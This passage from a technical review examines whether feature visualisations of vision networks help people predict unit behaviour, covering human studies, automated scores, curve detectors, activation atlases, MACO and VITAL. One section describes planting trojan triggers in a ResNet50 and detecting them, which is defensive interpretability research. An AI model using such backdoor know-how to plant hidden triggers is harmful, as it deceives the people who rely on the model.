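Borowski and colleagues' synthetic reference images also activated the channel about ten times as strongly as the natural ones. The researchers tested stopping the optimisation once the activation matched that of the photographs. The resulting images had much less contrast, looked no more natural and showed hardly any meaningful features, so matching the activations would probably have made the synthetic references less useful.

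### Other networks and less extreme photographs

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) ran the two-photograph test on nine networks to find out whether these results hold beyond GoogLeNet. They picked 84 units at random from each network and collected about 30 answers per unit. Over 1,900 people took part, and 76,000 of the more than 130,000 answers passed the quality checks.

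Participants scored about 80% with natural reference images for each of the nine networks. The researchers also tested seven of the networks with synthetic reference images, which were less helpful. The other two were vision transformers, for which the researchers knew of no generally accepted visualisation method.

Olah's settings had been tuned for GoogLeNet, so using them for every network might have put the others at a disadvantage. The researchers therefore ran at least 2,500 steps of optimisation for each unit and continued until the gradients stopped shrinking. They also adjusted how strongly the optimiser rewarded differences between a unit's images, using the highest setting at which the synthetic images still activated the unit at least as strongly as any photograph did. This made the images comparable in activation, but not necessarily in how easy they were to interpret. The rest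 of the method came from work on GoogLeNet.

Synthetic images from a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples were significantly more helpful than those from an ordinary ResNet-50 and every other network except GoogLeNet. This fits the connection between visualisations and adversarial examples, since when a network responds less to fine, unnatural patterns, the optimiser can increase activation less by adding them. Natural references were still much more helpful than synthetic ones for this ResNet-50. Across the seven networks, people's accuracy with synthetic references tended to be lower for better classifiers, while their accuracy with natural references showed no such trend.

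The standard test uses extreme photographs. In this study, the correct one was among the 200 or so that activated the unit most, out of about 1.3 million. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel also tested two versions of ResNet-50 with less extreme pairs. The strongly activating photograph came from the 99th percentile, so about 13,000 photographs activated the unit more, and the other photograph was correspondingly less extreme at the low end. Accuracy fell close to 50% with synthetic references, and it also fell sharply with natural ones.

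This result is the most damaging to the claim that visualisations help people predict a unit's behaviour, because nearly all the photographs a network receives produce less extreme activations than these. But it covers only one architecture, and the researchers didn't repeat the harder test on GoogLeNet, where synthetic images work comparatively well.

A harder test would be unfair if moderately activating photographs contained something quite different from the references. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel argue that this is unlikely because each unit's activations form a single peak that tapers off smoothly, with no separate cluster of high values. But a mixture can also produce a smooth distribution. If lipstick usually activates a unit slightly more than wild boar does, the two sets of activations can overlap without forming separate peaks, even though the strongest examples all show lipstick.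 La Rosa and colleagues found that a neuron's best description changes with its activation, which makes such a mixture a realistic possibility. In that case, the low score reflects content that the strongest examples leave out, and someone relying on those examples would miss it too.

### Replacing the participants with a program

Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units with people would cost about $25,000. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) replaced the participants with a program that solves the two-photograph test by comparing images using DreamSim, a similarity measure tuned to agree with human judgements.

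Let $q^+$ be the photograph that activates the unit strongly and $q^-$ the other one, and let $E^+$ and $E^-$ be the two sets of references. If $s(q, E)$ is the average similarity between a photograph and a set, the program calculates

$$M = \left[s(q^+, E^+) - s(q^+, E^-)\right] - \left[s(q^-, E^+) - s(q^-, E^-)\right].$$

$M$ is positive when the correct photograph resembles the strongly activating references more, relative to the weakly activating ones, than the other photograph does. The program turns it into a probability of answering correctly,

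$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha M}},$$

and averages $p$ over 20 pairs of photographs to get the unit's Machine Interpretability Score. The only free parameter, $\alpha$, controls how quickly the probability rises. The paper gives its value as 0.16, but this can't be right as the formula stands. DreamSim's similarities lie between −1 and 1, so $M$ is at most 4 and $p$ could never exceed about 0.65, whereas the paper reports average scores as high as 0.99. The researchers probably divided by 0.16 instead. An $M$ of 0.3 would then give a probability of about 0.87.

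With natural references, the scores correlated at 0.80 with human accuracy on individual units and at 0.98 for the averages of whole networks. The researchers estimated that even a perfect measure would reach only about 0.82 for individual units, because 30 answers give a noisy estimate of human accuracy. They then used the program to find the 42 untested units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest in both GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, and tested these on 236 people. As predicted, people did significantly better than average on the high-scoring units and significantly worse on the low-scoring ones.

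The program receives only the images and works without a hypothesis about what the unit detects. Its success suggests that people can also do well by judging which photograph looks more like the references. The instructions in the study of nine networks encouraged this, because participants had to choose which set of references fitted a photograph better. High accuracy therefore shows that the references resemble the right photographs, but participants can achieve it without knowing what the unit responds to.

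The program's scores for a network at different stages of training support this interpretation. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel trained a ResNet-50 for 100 passes through ImageNet and scored its units after each pass. The average was above 0.5 before training began, when the weights were random and many units seemed to depend on colour. It rose to about 0.93 after one pass, then declined while the classifier became more accurate. The researchers suggest that the network first learns simple detectors, such as those for colours and basic shapes, and later replaces them with more complex ones. If they are right, a high score often means that a unit responds to something simple and visible.

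They also scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. GoogLeNet had the highest average score, and more accurate classifiers tended to score lower. Most work on feature visualisation has used GoogLeNet, so its results may make vision networks in general seem easier to interpret than they are. But this comparison used natural reference images, so it doesn't directly measure how informative synthetic images are in the other networks.

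The researchers show in an appendix that the program can also work with feature visualisations, so people could use it to look for misleading ones. A score well below 0.5 would mean that a unit's visualisations looked more like the wrong photographs than the right ones, and people could then check that unit. But DreamSim is itself made of neural networks, which may process synthetic images in unusual ways, just as GoogLeNet does. Researchers would need to check it against human answers before using it for this purpose.

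Other automated measures assess the reference images without anyone having to predict an activation. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) introduces measures of how clearly a set of examples shares a theme and how many distinct meanings it contains, and checks them against human perception in user studies. A set with a clear theme can still mislead. For example, photographs of cows in meadows could suggest that a unit responds to cows when it responds only to grass.

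### How many answers could come from misleading images

Suppose the references lead participants to the right answer in a share $k$ of trials and to the wrong answer in a share $m$, and that participants guess in the rest. Their accuracy is then

$$k + \frac{1 - k - m}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{k - m}{2}.$$

Accuracy above 50% means that the share of trials in which the images helped, $k$, is larger than the share in which they misled, $m$. At 82% accuracy, $k$ exceeds $m$ by 0.64. The images may have helped in 64% of trials and never misled, with participants guessing in the other 36%, or they may have helped in 82% and misled in 18%, with nobody guessing. Online participants scored 65%, so the images could have misled them in anywhere from 0 to 35% of trials.

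The gap between synthetic and natural references is ambiguous in the same way. Participants would reach 92% accuracy with natural references if the images helped in 84% of trials, never misled them, and left them to guess in the rest. The drop to 82% with synthetic references could occur just because participants had to guess in another 20% of trials. The lower accuracy is therefore evidence that visualisations contain less usable information than photographs, but not that they give people false beliefs.

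Results for individual units can separate the two explanations, because a visualisation that usually misleads people should push accuracy on that unit below 50%. In Borowski and colleagues' experiment I, four out of ten participants chose correctly on the hardest channel with synthetic references. If ten people guessed, four or fewer would be correct about 38% of the time, so this is no evidence that the images misled anyone. With natural references, nine out of ten chose correctly on the same channel. On another channel, nine chose correctly with synthetic references and four with natural ones.

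None of the 36 randomly chosen GoogLeNet channels scored below four out of ten, so strongly misleading visualisations probably occur in fewer than one channel in ten, at least for extreme photographs. If one channel in ten had visualisations that led four people out of five to the wrong photograph, each of those channels would have only about a 12% chance of getting at least four correct answers from ten people. The chance that none of the 36 channels scored below four would then be about 4%. The experiment was too small to rule out rarer cases, or channels whose images mislead only slightly more than half of the people who see them.

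In the occlusion experiment, accuracy was clearly below 50% for one of the 18 channels, which came from an early layer. The photographs, rather than the visualisation, may be responsible. For most channels, accuracy was similar in all five conditions, including the one with no references. If people expect the main object in a photograph to matter but the channel responds to the background, they will choose wrongly whatever references they see. We could attribute the low accuracy to the visualisation only if people who saw it did worse than people who saw no references.

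Confidence on wrong answers could also help separate guesses from false beliefs, but Borowski and colleagues' main analysis compares confidence only on correct answers. The closest evidence comes from the online repetition, where participants seemed more confident with synthetic references than those in the laboratory, although their accuracy was 65% instead of 82%. The online participants may have been overconfident, or the laboratory participants may have rated their confidence lower on synthetic trials because they also saw the easier natural ones, which the online participants did not.

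Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel have already published the data needed for a better test, including every participant's answers and confidence ratings for all nine networks. With 30 answers for a unit, guessing would produce six or fewer correct answers for fewer than one unit in 1,000. Anyone could search the data for units with scores this low under synthetic references but not under natural ones, and check whether participants were highly confident in their wrong answers.

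## Cases where conclusions from visualisations were tested on other evidence

The two-photograph test measures what people learn from visualisations on average across many units. Researchers who study a single unit closely can state what they think it detects, predict from that how it should respond to inputs they haven't tried, and check the prediction. A few such cases are the best evidence that people can learn something true about a network from unrealistic images.

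### Dumbbells with arms attached

In the Google blog post *Inceptionism*, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) optimised images for categories such as "banana" and "dumbbell", requiring neighbouring pixels to be correlated, as they are in photographs. The "dumbbell" images contained distorted dumbbells, but always with part of a muscular weightlifter attached. The researchers concluded that the network had "failed to completely distill the essence of a dumbbell", and suggested that it might never have been shown one without an arm holding it.

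The post reports no test of this on photographs. The pictures are fairly good evidence that arms raise the "dumbbell" score, because correlated pixels alone don't favour arms. They are much weaker evidence that the network needs an arm to recognise a dumbbell. Suppose a dumbbell alone gets a raw score of 20, an arm adds 2, and any score above 12 beats every other category. The optimiser will still add the arm to raise the score, even though the network recognises the dumbbell without it.

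Anyone with the network and its training set could settle the question. They could count how many of the training photographs labelled "dumbbell" include an arm. They could also test the network on photographs of dumbbells on a rack, to see whether it recognises them without an arm, and on photographs of bare arms, to see whether an arm alone produces the label. Mordvintsev and colleagues wrote that visualisation can help to correct such "training mishaps", but someone who added photographs of dumbbells without arms to the training set because of these visualisations might be fixing a fault that the network doesn't have.

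### Drawing curves for a curve detector

Researchers have tested a family of ten units in 3b, an early layer of GoogLeNet, far more thoroughly. Their visualisations show curved lines in garish colours, with short lines sticking out at right angles, and each unit's curves have a particular orientation. The obvious hypothesis is that each unit detects curves at that orientation. *Curve Detectors* tests this mainly on unit 3b:379.

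In the first test, the researchers sampled patches of ImageNet photographs across the unit's whole range of activations, avoiding the common mistake of looking only at the strongest. The strongest activations came from curves like those in the visualisation, and weaker ones from curves that were too flat or slightly rotated. Straight lines left the unit close to its threshold. The patches that pushed it furthest below the threshold contained curves more than 45 degrees away from its preferred orientation. Nick Cammarata, one of the researchers, then labelled over 800 patches by hand without seeing the activations, sorting them into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and patches without a curve. The four groups separated cleanly by activation.

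This evidence is weaker for low activations, which are by far the most common. The unit is active for only 11% of patches, and many of the patches that activate it weakly had not been labelled as curves. The researchers therefore measured how much each level of activation contributes to the unit's average output. An activation of 500 in one patch out of 1,000 contributes as much as an activation of 5 in one patch out of ten. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the output. The researchers suspected that labelling errors and noisy images explained the rest. After looking at hundreds of curves, Cammarata had begun to see afterimages and couldn't always tell whether a faint curve was there.

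To check the doubtful patches, they multiplied the activations in the previous layer by the unit's weights and visualised the result. Faint curves appeared in many patches where Cammarata had seen none. They took this as a sign that the unit sometimes outperforms people, but it isn't independent evidence, because the unit's weights are arranged along a curve and multiplying by them could produce a faint curve from a patch without one. Repeating the calculation on patches of pure noise would show how often this happens.

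Drawings gave a cleaner test, because the researchers could vary one property at a time. Simple drawn curves activated the unit by up to 24 standard deviations more than the average patch, and the best ones had an orientation and curvature similar to those in the visualisation. Sharp corners produced weaker responses, which grew as the researchers rounded the corner into an arc. Changing the colours made little difference, so taking the visualisation's colours literally would have been a mistake. When the researchers rotated photographs that activated one unit, its activation fell and the next unit in the family became more active.

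The curve detectors' weights are consistent with their responses. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) shows that each detector receives positive weights from simpler curve detectors in the previous layer, arranged along the path of the curve it responds to most strongly. Curves in the opposite orientation inhibit it. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) used this account to build curve detectors from scratch, setting the weights by hand. These responded to drawn curves approximately as the trained ones did, over a range of sizes and orientations. That would be unlikely if the account had missed the main mechanism. It could still have missed a secondary one, since the comparison used drawn curves and *Zoom In* mentions many smaller weights whose role the researchers didn't understand.

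*'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* makes the finding less surprising. It describes an experiment in which researchers showed the units of an image classifier 362 drawn shapes that neuroscientists had used to study real neurons. They found responses to shape resembling those in V4, a visual area of the cortex. They didn't test the visualisations of GoogLeNet's units, but they too found units that respond systematically to outlines.

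The hypothesis about 3b:379 therefore survived several tests that could have refuted it. It predicts individual responses imprecisely, because barely visible changes to a drawn curve sometimes shifted the activation by several standard deviations. The case doesn't contradict Geirhos and colleagues, whose comparison covered only last-layer units.

### Readings that changed

Many of the photographs that activate 3b:379 most strongly show clocks. Someone with only these photographs might have called it a clock detector. The visualisation corrects this mistake because it has curves but no clock. Proponents had such cases in mind when they argued that optimisation separates what causes a unit to activate from what merely accompanies the cause. Testing the unit on drawn curves would also have corrected the mistake, but the researchers needed a reason to draw curves.

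By contrast, photographs overturned the first description of 4a:406, a unit in the next layer. It seemed to detect curves facing upwards, but it also responded at two other angles for no apparent reason. Photographs explained these extra responses. According to *Curve Detectors*, the unit responds to the rims of cups and pans seen at an angle, so it is better described as a detector of tilted circles. The first description seems to have come as much from the unit's responses to curves at different angles as from its visualisation, so this isn't purely a failure of feature visualisation. A test with synthetic stimuli can also support a description that photographs then overturn. The researchers also use the unit to show how subjective such descriptions can be, since a curve detector and a detector of cup rims overlap a great deal.

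*Feature Visualization* reports a similar correction, in which a supposed dog unit turned out to respond to fur. In both cases, the people who made the mistake found it themselves and reported it in the same article. Researchers who drop a wrong guess after looking at some photographs have little reason to publish it, so we can infer almost nothing from the small number of published reversals about how often first readings are wrong. *Zoom In* acknowledges that many researchers are sceptical of meaningful units in general and think that earlier reports of them were mistaken.

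*Zoom In* also contains examples that support the method. The visualisation of one unit in GoogLeNet shows a dog's head with impossible geometry, yet the photographs that activate the unit also show dogs' heads. For a unit that responds to both cats and cars, visualisations show whiskers, furry legs and shiny bodywork. Optimisation could easily have produced only one of these features, as it would in the example of the lipstick and the boar, but here it produced all three.

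### Editing photographs to change the label

If a visualisation correctly shows what a network associates with a category, adding that feature to a photograph should make the network more likely to assign the photograph to that category. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) tested this with GoogLeNet in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*.

They ran a million training photographs through the network and recorded the activations of one layer at one random position in each. They arranged these million lists of numbers on a flat map so that similar ones lay close together, divided the map into cells, averaged the activations in each cell and made a feature visualisation of the average. The result, an activation atlas, looks like a mosaic of fur, water, wheels and lettering. For each cell they also estimated which categories it supports. If $h$ is the list of activations and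 $s_c$ the raw score of category $c$, the estimate is

$$h \cdot \nabla_h s_c,$$

which multiplies each activation by the rate at which increasing it would raise the score.

To compare two categories, the researchers placed atlas cells that support one on the left and cells that support the other on the right. Between "grey whale" and "great white shark", a cell on the shark side seemed to combine the red stitching of a baseball with a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. When the researchers pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, the network's top label changed to "great white shark", and with a larger baseball it changed to "baseball". Between "snorkel" and "scuba diver", a round, shiny, metallic cell on the diver side also supported "steam locomotive", which suggested that the network was using parts of its locomotive detector to recognise air tanks. Pasting a similar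 object onto a photograph of a snorkeller had the predicted effect. Adding noodles, which the atlas linked to "wok", to a frying pan was less effective, as the researchers had some reason to expect, because the noodles lay closer to the middle of the comparison.

The researchers then tried ten patches, each on 1,000 photographs of the relevant category. The patches changed the label to the intended category in about two photographs out of five. Placing each patch in the best of four corners at the most effective size raised this to about one in two, though part of the gain comes from having several attempts. They also pasted patches of random noise onto the photographs, to check that the baseball didn't work merely by covering the whale.

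This is probably the most persuasive case for the method, because it produced a specific, surprising prediction about photographs. No one looking at sharks would think of trying a baseball. The atlas also has a better starting point than an ordinary visualisation, because it uses combinations of activations that photographs produce, and synthetic images only make them visible.

The contribution of the images themselves is less certain. The estimate of which categories a cell supports had already linked the shark cell to the labels for "baseball" and other balls, so someone who saw only these labels might have chosen the same patch. The noise control is also limited, because noise covers the whale but isn't an object. If a tomato or a red cushion changed the label just as often, the stitching would not be the explanation. Pasting on unrelated objects of the same size and colour would test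 this.

Carter and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one network, that some pairs of categories yielded no patch that worked, and that patches made by adversarial optimisation work far more reliably. They value their own patches because people thought of them after looking at the atlas.

### Intervening on a visualised feature

Editing a photograph changes what goes into the network. Researchers can also change the network itself, and recent work on sparse autoencoder features does this. *SALVE* trains a sparse autoencoder on the last hidden layer of a ResNet-18 that distinguishes the categories of Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet. One feature's visualisation developed from noise into circles and then into something with the dimpled texture of a golf ball. The paper then tests what such features do by editing the weights that lead to the categories,

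$$w'_{ij} = w_{ij} \cdot \max(0,\ 1 - \alpha |c_j|),$$

where $w_{ij}$ connects activation $j$ to category $i$, $c_j$ is the feature's contribution to that activation and $\alpha$ is the strength of the edit. With $\alpha = 1$, a weight whose activation has $c_j = 0.5$ falls by half, and a weight with $c_j = 0$ doesn't change.

Suppressing the "church" feature reduced the network's accuracy on churches to almost zero but had little effect on other categories. In a picture that contained both a church and a golf ball, suppressing the feature changed the label from "church" to "golf ball". The procedure also worked on a vision transformer and on a dataset of 100 categories, though the side effects were larger on that dataset.

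These edits are good evidence that the features matter to the classifier, but they hardly test the visualisations. The paper had already matched each feature to a category by averaging its activations over photographs of that category. Suppressing the church feature would have had the same effect if its visualisation had looked like a golf ball or like nothing recognisable. To test the visualisation, one would have to show it to people who don't know the feature's category and ask them which labels the classifier will predict less accurately after the edit.

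One result in the paper suggests that it would be hard to predict from images alone how suppressing a feature affects accuracy. The photographs that most activated a "tower" feature included churches and petrol pumps with tower-like shapes. Suppressing the feature reduced accuracy on petrol pumps but left churches largely unaffected, although churches are more obviously associated with towers. The paper's explanation is that the network can also recognise churches by other features, such as stained glass, but depends on the tower feature for some old, column-shaped petrol pumps. Even an accurate image of what activates a feature does not show whether the network can rely on other features instead. Accuracy on chain saws also rose slightly, which no one would have predicted from the visualisation or the photographs.

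Photographs are not a perfect check either. *Probing the Probes* uses optimised images to check directions found by training a simple classifier to recognise a concept such as "horse". The researchers collected photographs without horses that this classifier mistook for horses, and trained a second classifier on them as if they showed horses. Across 148 concepts, the second kind of classifier recognised the true concept with 74% accuracy, although it had never been trained on an example of it. The ordinary kind reached 81%, and guessing would give 50%. Much of the ordinary classifier's success must therefore come from things that merely accompany the concept. Tests on photographs would support the label "horse" well even though it is partly wrong, and the optimised image provides a check on that conclusion.

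### Showing optimised images to animals

Neuroscientists have shown animals images optimised on a computer. In 2019, Walker and colleagues did this with mice and Bashivan and colleagues with monkeys, and both groups reported that the images drove neurons strongly. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* describes a recent version of the procedure, known as an inception loop. The researchers showed awake mice 5,100 photographs from ImageNet while recording thousands of neurons in the primary visual cortex. They trained a convolutional network to predict each neuron's response, used the network to synthesise new images, and showed these to the mice while recording the same neurons.

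A synthetic image that excites a real neuron can't be just an artefact of the computer model, which is impressive when the image may look like no photograph. But the experiment tests whether a model trained on responses to photographs can be used to predict the response to a synthetic image. Feature visualisation relies on the reverse inference, from the synthetic image to responses to photographs. This kind of confirmation is also unnecessary for an artificial network, because researchers can optimise the image on the network itself and measure the activation exactly.

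Strong activation doesn't establish what a neuron contributes to natural vision either. The animal may never encounter the optimised pattern, in which case the neuron always fires at lower rates in everyday vision. Many different images may excite the neuron equally, and the mouse study used its loop to look for them. The neuron may also convey information by firing less than usual, so *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* searches about 1.28 million photographs and 200,000 rendered scenes for the images that activate each modelled neuron least, as well as those that activate it most. Even a complete list of what excites and suppresses a neuron wouldn't show whether the animal uses its signal. Testing this requires silencing the neuron and seeing whether the animal's perception changes, much as *SALVE* suppresses a feature and measures the network's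 accuracy.

### Faults chosen in advance

Researchers chose most of these cases because they were clear. *Curve Detectors* explains that curves are easy to draw and that the units lie only a few layers from the input. Carter and colleagues say they cherry-picked some of their comparisons. This is sensible for a demonstration, but it means the cases can't show how often conclusions from visualisations are right. If researchers formed 100 hypotheses, of which 30 were true, and published only the five clearest, all five might pass their tests.

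Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, avoided much of this problem by planting faults in a network before anyone visualised it. They retrained a ResNet50 on slightly altered data so that certain triggers produced the wrong label. Such planted faults are called trojans. The researchers picked the wrong labels at random from ImageNet's categories, and chose triggers that members of the public would recognise. There were twelve trojans, four of each kind:

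- A patch pasted into the photograph, such as a smiley face that makes the network answer "bullfrog".
- A change of style over the whole photograph, such as an elephant-skin texture that produces "ice cream".
- An object that occurs naturally in the photograph, such as a fork that produces "cicada".

The researchers then used nine methods to make images for each wrong label and asked people to pick the trigger from eight options. A separate group of 100 people saw each method's images, and another 100 saw the images from all nine. Random guessing would be correct 12.5% of the time.

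| Method | How it produces its images | How well people did |
|---|---|---|
| TABOR | Optimises a trigger, with penalties on its size | No clear success |
| Feature visualisation in Fourier space, for inner neurons or for the wrong label's output unit | Adjusts the strength of waves, as in *Feature Visualization* | No clear success |
| Feature visualisation with a pattern-producing network, for inner neurons | A small network computes each pixel's colour from its position | Worse than for the output unit |
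| The same, for the wrong label's output unit | As above | Among the best |
| Adversarial patch | Optimises a patch pasted into photographs | Between the best and worst groups |
| Robust feature-level adversaries, two versions | Use an image generator to make the patch | Among the best |
| SNAFUE | Finds natural patches that resemble synthetic ones | Among the best |

With the best method, people chose correctly 49% of the time. If those who didn't recognise the trigger guessed evenly among the eight options, the images must have helped in at least 42% of answers. No method generally worked for the four style trojans. If people only guessed at those, they must have averaged about 67% on the other eight trojans. People who saw images from all nine methods did best overall, but not by a significant margin.

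Feature visualisation in Fourier space, the version that critics have mostly tested, failed here. Optimising the same output unit in the same network with a different image representation gave one of the best results. Different people also saw each set of images, so this comes close to the comparison missing from the work on regularisers. It suggests that the image prior can cause a poor visualisation. However, the result may depend on the settings chosen for each method, and recognising a trigger isn't the same as predicting responses to new photographs.

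Visualising inner neurons gave few useful clues under either representation. For each wrong label, Casper and colleagues visualised the ten neurons in the penultimate layer that raised its score the most. They suggest that networks usually recognise a trigger through many neurons together, and that most of what a single neuron responds to is unrelated to the trigger. This counts against the common practice of explaining a network's behaviour by visualising a few of its hidden units.

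Synthetic images can reveal a trojan's trigger, such as a smiley-face patch, even when none of the available photographs contain it. In tests, 16 methods that highlight the important pixels in a given image mostly struggled to do better than a simple edge detector, even when the image contained the trigger.

The natural-object trojans matter most for conclusions about ordinary photographs, though. Browsing the photographs that the network assigns to each class might have revealed their triggers, but the nine methods didn't include this simpler search. About one training photograph in 1,500 contained a given trigger. At that rate, about 33 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs would contain a fork. The network mislabels about 31% of such photographs as "cicada", so someone browsing its "cicada" photographs would see around ten with forks and would probably notice them.

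The benchmark is easier than real debugging in one respect, because this kind of training tends to create a strong association between trigger and label. But a strong association isn't necessarily easy to find. People couldn't identify the style triggers, even though these worked on 82% to 100% of photographs, compared with only 31% to 43% for the natural objects.

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that a team led by Jieun Yun later beat the 49% record by refining one of the generator-based methods. Entrants also tried to identify four more natural-object trojans whose triggers the organisers had kept secret. Yun's team and another entry, TextCAVs, each found all four. Two entries found three, and one that used SNAFUE found one. TextCAVs ranked words by how sensitive the network was to the concepts they name, and produced no images.

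Arush Tagade and Jessica Rumbelow found three of the trojans, using the method closest to ordinary feature visualisation. They noticed that maximising a category's score tended to hide the trojans behind stronger, legitimate features of the category, so they changed the objective to favour the direction of the activations over their size. Even then, the legitimate features often dominated. This is direct evidence that visualising a unit's peak response can hide its other responses, in this case the responses to the trojans that people were looking for.

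Both entries with a perfect score compared the faulty network with a clean one, which let them discard whatever the two networks had in common. Someone checking a network for unknown faults usually has no copy known to be free of them.

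## Natural examples and more natural-looking visualisations as alternatives

A researcher who distrusts strange-looking visualisations can study photographs instead, or make visualisations that look more like photographs. Photographs did better than synthetic images in the two-photograph test (92% against 82% in its first experiment), and several groups have since tried to make synthetic images more natural. But the original argument for optimisation was that it adds only what raises the unit's activation. The realism in every method in this section comes from a source other than the unit, so a reader must work out which parts of the picture the unit responds to.

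### How dataset examples depend on the dataset

Dataset examples are natural, but they come from one particular dataset, and another dataset can give a different impression of the same unit. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) reports this effect in a language model. The sentences that most strongly activated a neuron often shared an obvious theme, as if the neuron encoded one simple concept, but the top sentences from a different dataset suggested a different theme for the same neuron. The paper attributes this partly to the datasets, each of which covers only a narrow slice of possible English sentences.

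Suppose a neuron's activation is 8 for song lyrics, 7 for dates and 6 for legal clauses. The top sentences from an encyclopaedia with no lyrics will be about dates, and the top sentences from a set of contracts may all be legal clauses. Each list looks coherent but describes the neuron incompletely. More examples from the top of the same list may not help, because a large encyclopaedia has thousands of dates, but searching a second collection would reveal the problem.

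Image collections have gaps too. If a unit responds to something that appears in one photograph in 100,000, a collection of 50,000 photographs has about a 61% chance of containing no example of it. Someone studying an ImageNet classifier can search the whole training set, but that set doesn't cover everything the network will process in use.

Zhou and colleagues also argue that choosing examples with an activation cutoff makes the selection unstable. They measure the difference between two selections with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which becomes infinite when the first selection includes images that the second excludes. Raising the cutoff from 5 to 5.01 is enough to make it infinite. But an infinite divergence doesn't mean the selection has changed much. If the share of photographs above a given activation falls by a factor of $e$ with each extra unit of activation, raising the cutoff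 by 0.01 removes only 1% of the selected photographs. In their own two-dimensional test, a small increase in the target activation moved 1.7–3.5% of the probability with a cutoff, and 1.3–1.9% with the smoother method they prefer.

The other criticism concerns small collections. Instead of using a cutoff, one can weight each photograph in proportion to $e^{\beta s}$, where $s$ is its activation and $\beta$ sets how strongly activation counts. If the three best photographs have activations of 20, 18 and 17 and $\beta$ is 1, the first gets 84% of their combined weight. The selection is then effectively one photograph, which may also contain things unrelated to the feature.

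Researchers can avoid much of this by sampling photographs across the whole range of activations, as the study of curve detectors did. But this sampling doesn't show which parts of a photograph cause the activation, because photographs also include things that the unit ignores.

### MACO fixes the frequencies and leaves the phases free

The best-known attempt to make visualisations more natural without a generator is MACO (magnitude-constrained optimisation). Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, developed it because Olah's Fourier method worked poorly on newer networks. Olah's method gave images for a vision transformer that had far more high-frequency content than photographs do, which the researchers didn't see in older networks such as VGG.

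Each of the waves that make up an image has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its crests fall. MACO treats the two differently:

1. Measure the magnitude of every wave in a large set of photographs, such as ImageNet, and take the average for each wave.
2. Combine these average magnitudes with a set of starting phases to make an image.
3. Crop a random part of the image (about a quarter of it, on average), add a little noise, and run the result through the network.
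4. Calculate how the unit's activation changes with each phase, and adjust the phases to raise it.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, for 256 steps in the paper's experiments, without ever changing the magnitudes.

If $r$ stands for the average magnitudes, $\varphi$ for the phases, $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ for the conversion from waves to pixels and $\tau$ for the random crop and noise, the method solves

$$\varphi^* = \arg\max_\varphi\ \mathbb{E}_\tau\!\left[s\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi}))\big)\right].$$

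The method has no penalty weight to tune. The optimiser can't fill the image with fine noise because the fine waves keep their usual low strength, and it can't raise the overall contrast because the magnitudes determine the sum of the squared pixel values.

This doesn't guarantee a natural image, because very different pictures can have the same magnitudes. For example, the four-pixel row (1, 0, 0, 0) has one bright pixel, while (½, ½, ½, −½) has three equally bright pixels and a dark one. The Fourier transform of each row has four waves, all with magnitude 1, so the two transforms differ only in their phases.

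The same is true of full-sized images. Natural magnitudes with random phases give cloudy noise that contains no objects, although it meets MACO's constraint exactly. Fel and colleagues chose to fix the magnitudes because experiments on human vision suggest that people recognise objects mainly by phase. But this means that MACO leaves phase free, even though phase largely determines whether an image looks like anything. The constraint also applies only to the whole image, while the network receives crops. One part of the image can therefore have much more fine detail than photographs usually do if other parts have less.

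According to the paper's abstract, the constraint ensures that the images "lie in the space of natural images". The main text describes them more accurately as "naturally plausible in the frequency domain", which is all that the constraint ensures. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) repeat the stronger claim in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, writing that MACO ensures that an image "remains within the natural image distribution".

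Their system, TEXTER, relies on this constraint. It finds the six neurons that contributed most to a prediction, uses MACO to make an image that activates them, and selects the phrases that best match the image. Their results suggest that the constraint isn't sufficient. They measured how well the images preserve the features behind the original predictions. For a vision transformer, one score, probably the share of images for which the classifier repeats its original prediction, was 0.11 when they visualised the network's neurons directly and 0.99 when they visualised sparse autoencoder features, although both sets of images had natural magnitudes.

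TEXTER could also keep its users from noticing a poor image. It selects each explanation from a list of about 130 phrases that language models wrote for the predicted category. If the prediction is "cat", a phrase such as "whisker spots" will sound reasonable even if the image doesn't show any.

### VITAL copies the activations of photographs

VITAL constrains the network's activations instead of the image's frequencies. Görgün and colleagues search for an image that produces activations similar to those of real images in several layers, rather than one that maximises a unit's activation. To visualise a category, they use 50 random training photographs of it. For a hidden unit, they use the 50 image patches that activate it most, each from a different photograph.

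The method compares activations one channel at a time, after sorting them. Take an invented channel with four positions. One reference photograph gives activations of 9, 1, 0 and 0 in descending order, and another gives 7, 3, 0 and 0, so the averages are 8, 2, 0 and 0. The synthetic image currently gives 4, 6, 3 and 5. Its highest activation, 6, gets the target 8, the next highest gets the target 2, and the other two get 0. The mean squared difference is

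$$\frac{(4-0)^2 + (6-8)^2 + (3-0)^2 + (5-2)^2}{4} = 9.5.$$

The optimiser changes the pixels to reduce the sum of these differences across all channels and layers. This discourages repetition, because a pattern that covers the frame activates a channel everywhere, while in photographs the channel may be active in only a few places.

Because of the sorting, an ear also counts equally wherever it appears, so the comparison doesn't penalise an image for its layout, as the whole-layer correlation of Geirhos and colleagues can. But nothing directly requires the ear to be attached to a head. Görgün and colleagues acknowledge that matching distributions loses local detail, and give the example of a Persian cat with an unrealistic structure.

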